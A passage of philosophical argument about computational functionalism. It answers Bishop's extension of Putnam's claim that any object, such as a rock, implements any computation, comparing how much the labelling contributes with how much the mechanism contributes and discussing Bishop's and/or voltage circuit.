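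This is a good explanation of why Putnam's method seems like cheating, but it is incomplete as a defence against Bishop. Limits of this kind describe how the work grows as the states get longer, so they don't constrain a single finite run. Bishop needs only the labels for one trace between t1 and tk. These form a finite list, which is easy to read off however much work went into writing it. Wolpert and Korbel can exclude the list because it omits the states that the run never enters, but someone persuaded by the pruning argument can't use that reason to deny the rock an experience.

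A computationalist might keep the idea behind the restriction by comparing how much the labels contribute with how much the system contributes. The controller's five labels stay the same whether a run lasts seven moments or seven million, because the mechanism produces the order of the states. A rock needs a longer list for every extra moment, since the order comes from the list. This comparison applies to a single run, and deleting an unused branch doesn't make the robot need a longer list. But the comparison overstates the counter's contribution when the robot only repeats a short loop, so it would have to be combined with a condition on separate parts.

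Labels can be assigned to a system's states without hiding a computation in the labels. Bishop describes a circuit that outputs 5 volts only if both of its inputs are at 5 volts. The circuit computes "and" if 5 volts means "true", and "or" if 0 volts means "true". He concludes that what a system computes always depends on an observer's mapping. But each of these mappings uses only two labels and gives the right output for all four combinations of inputs, so the circuit does the computing under both. Bishop also concedes in a footnote that fewer interpretations remain consistent as a system becomes more complicated. An object can have more than one accurate description as a computer without every such description being accurate.
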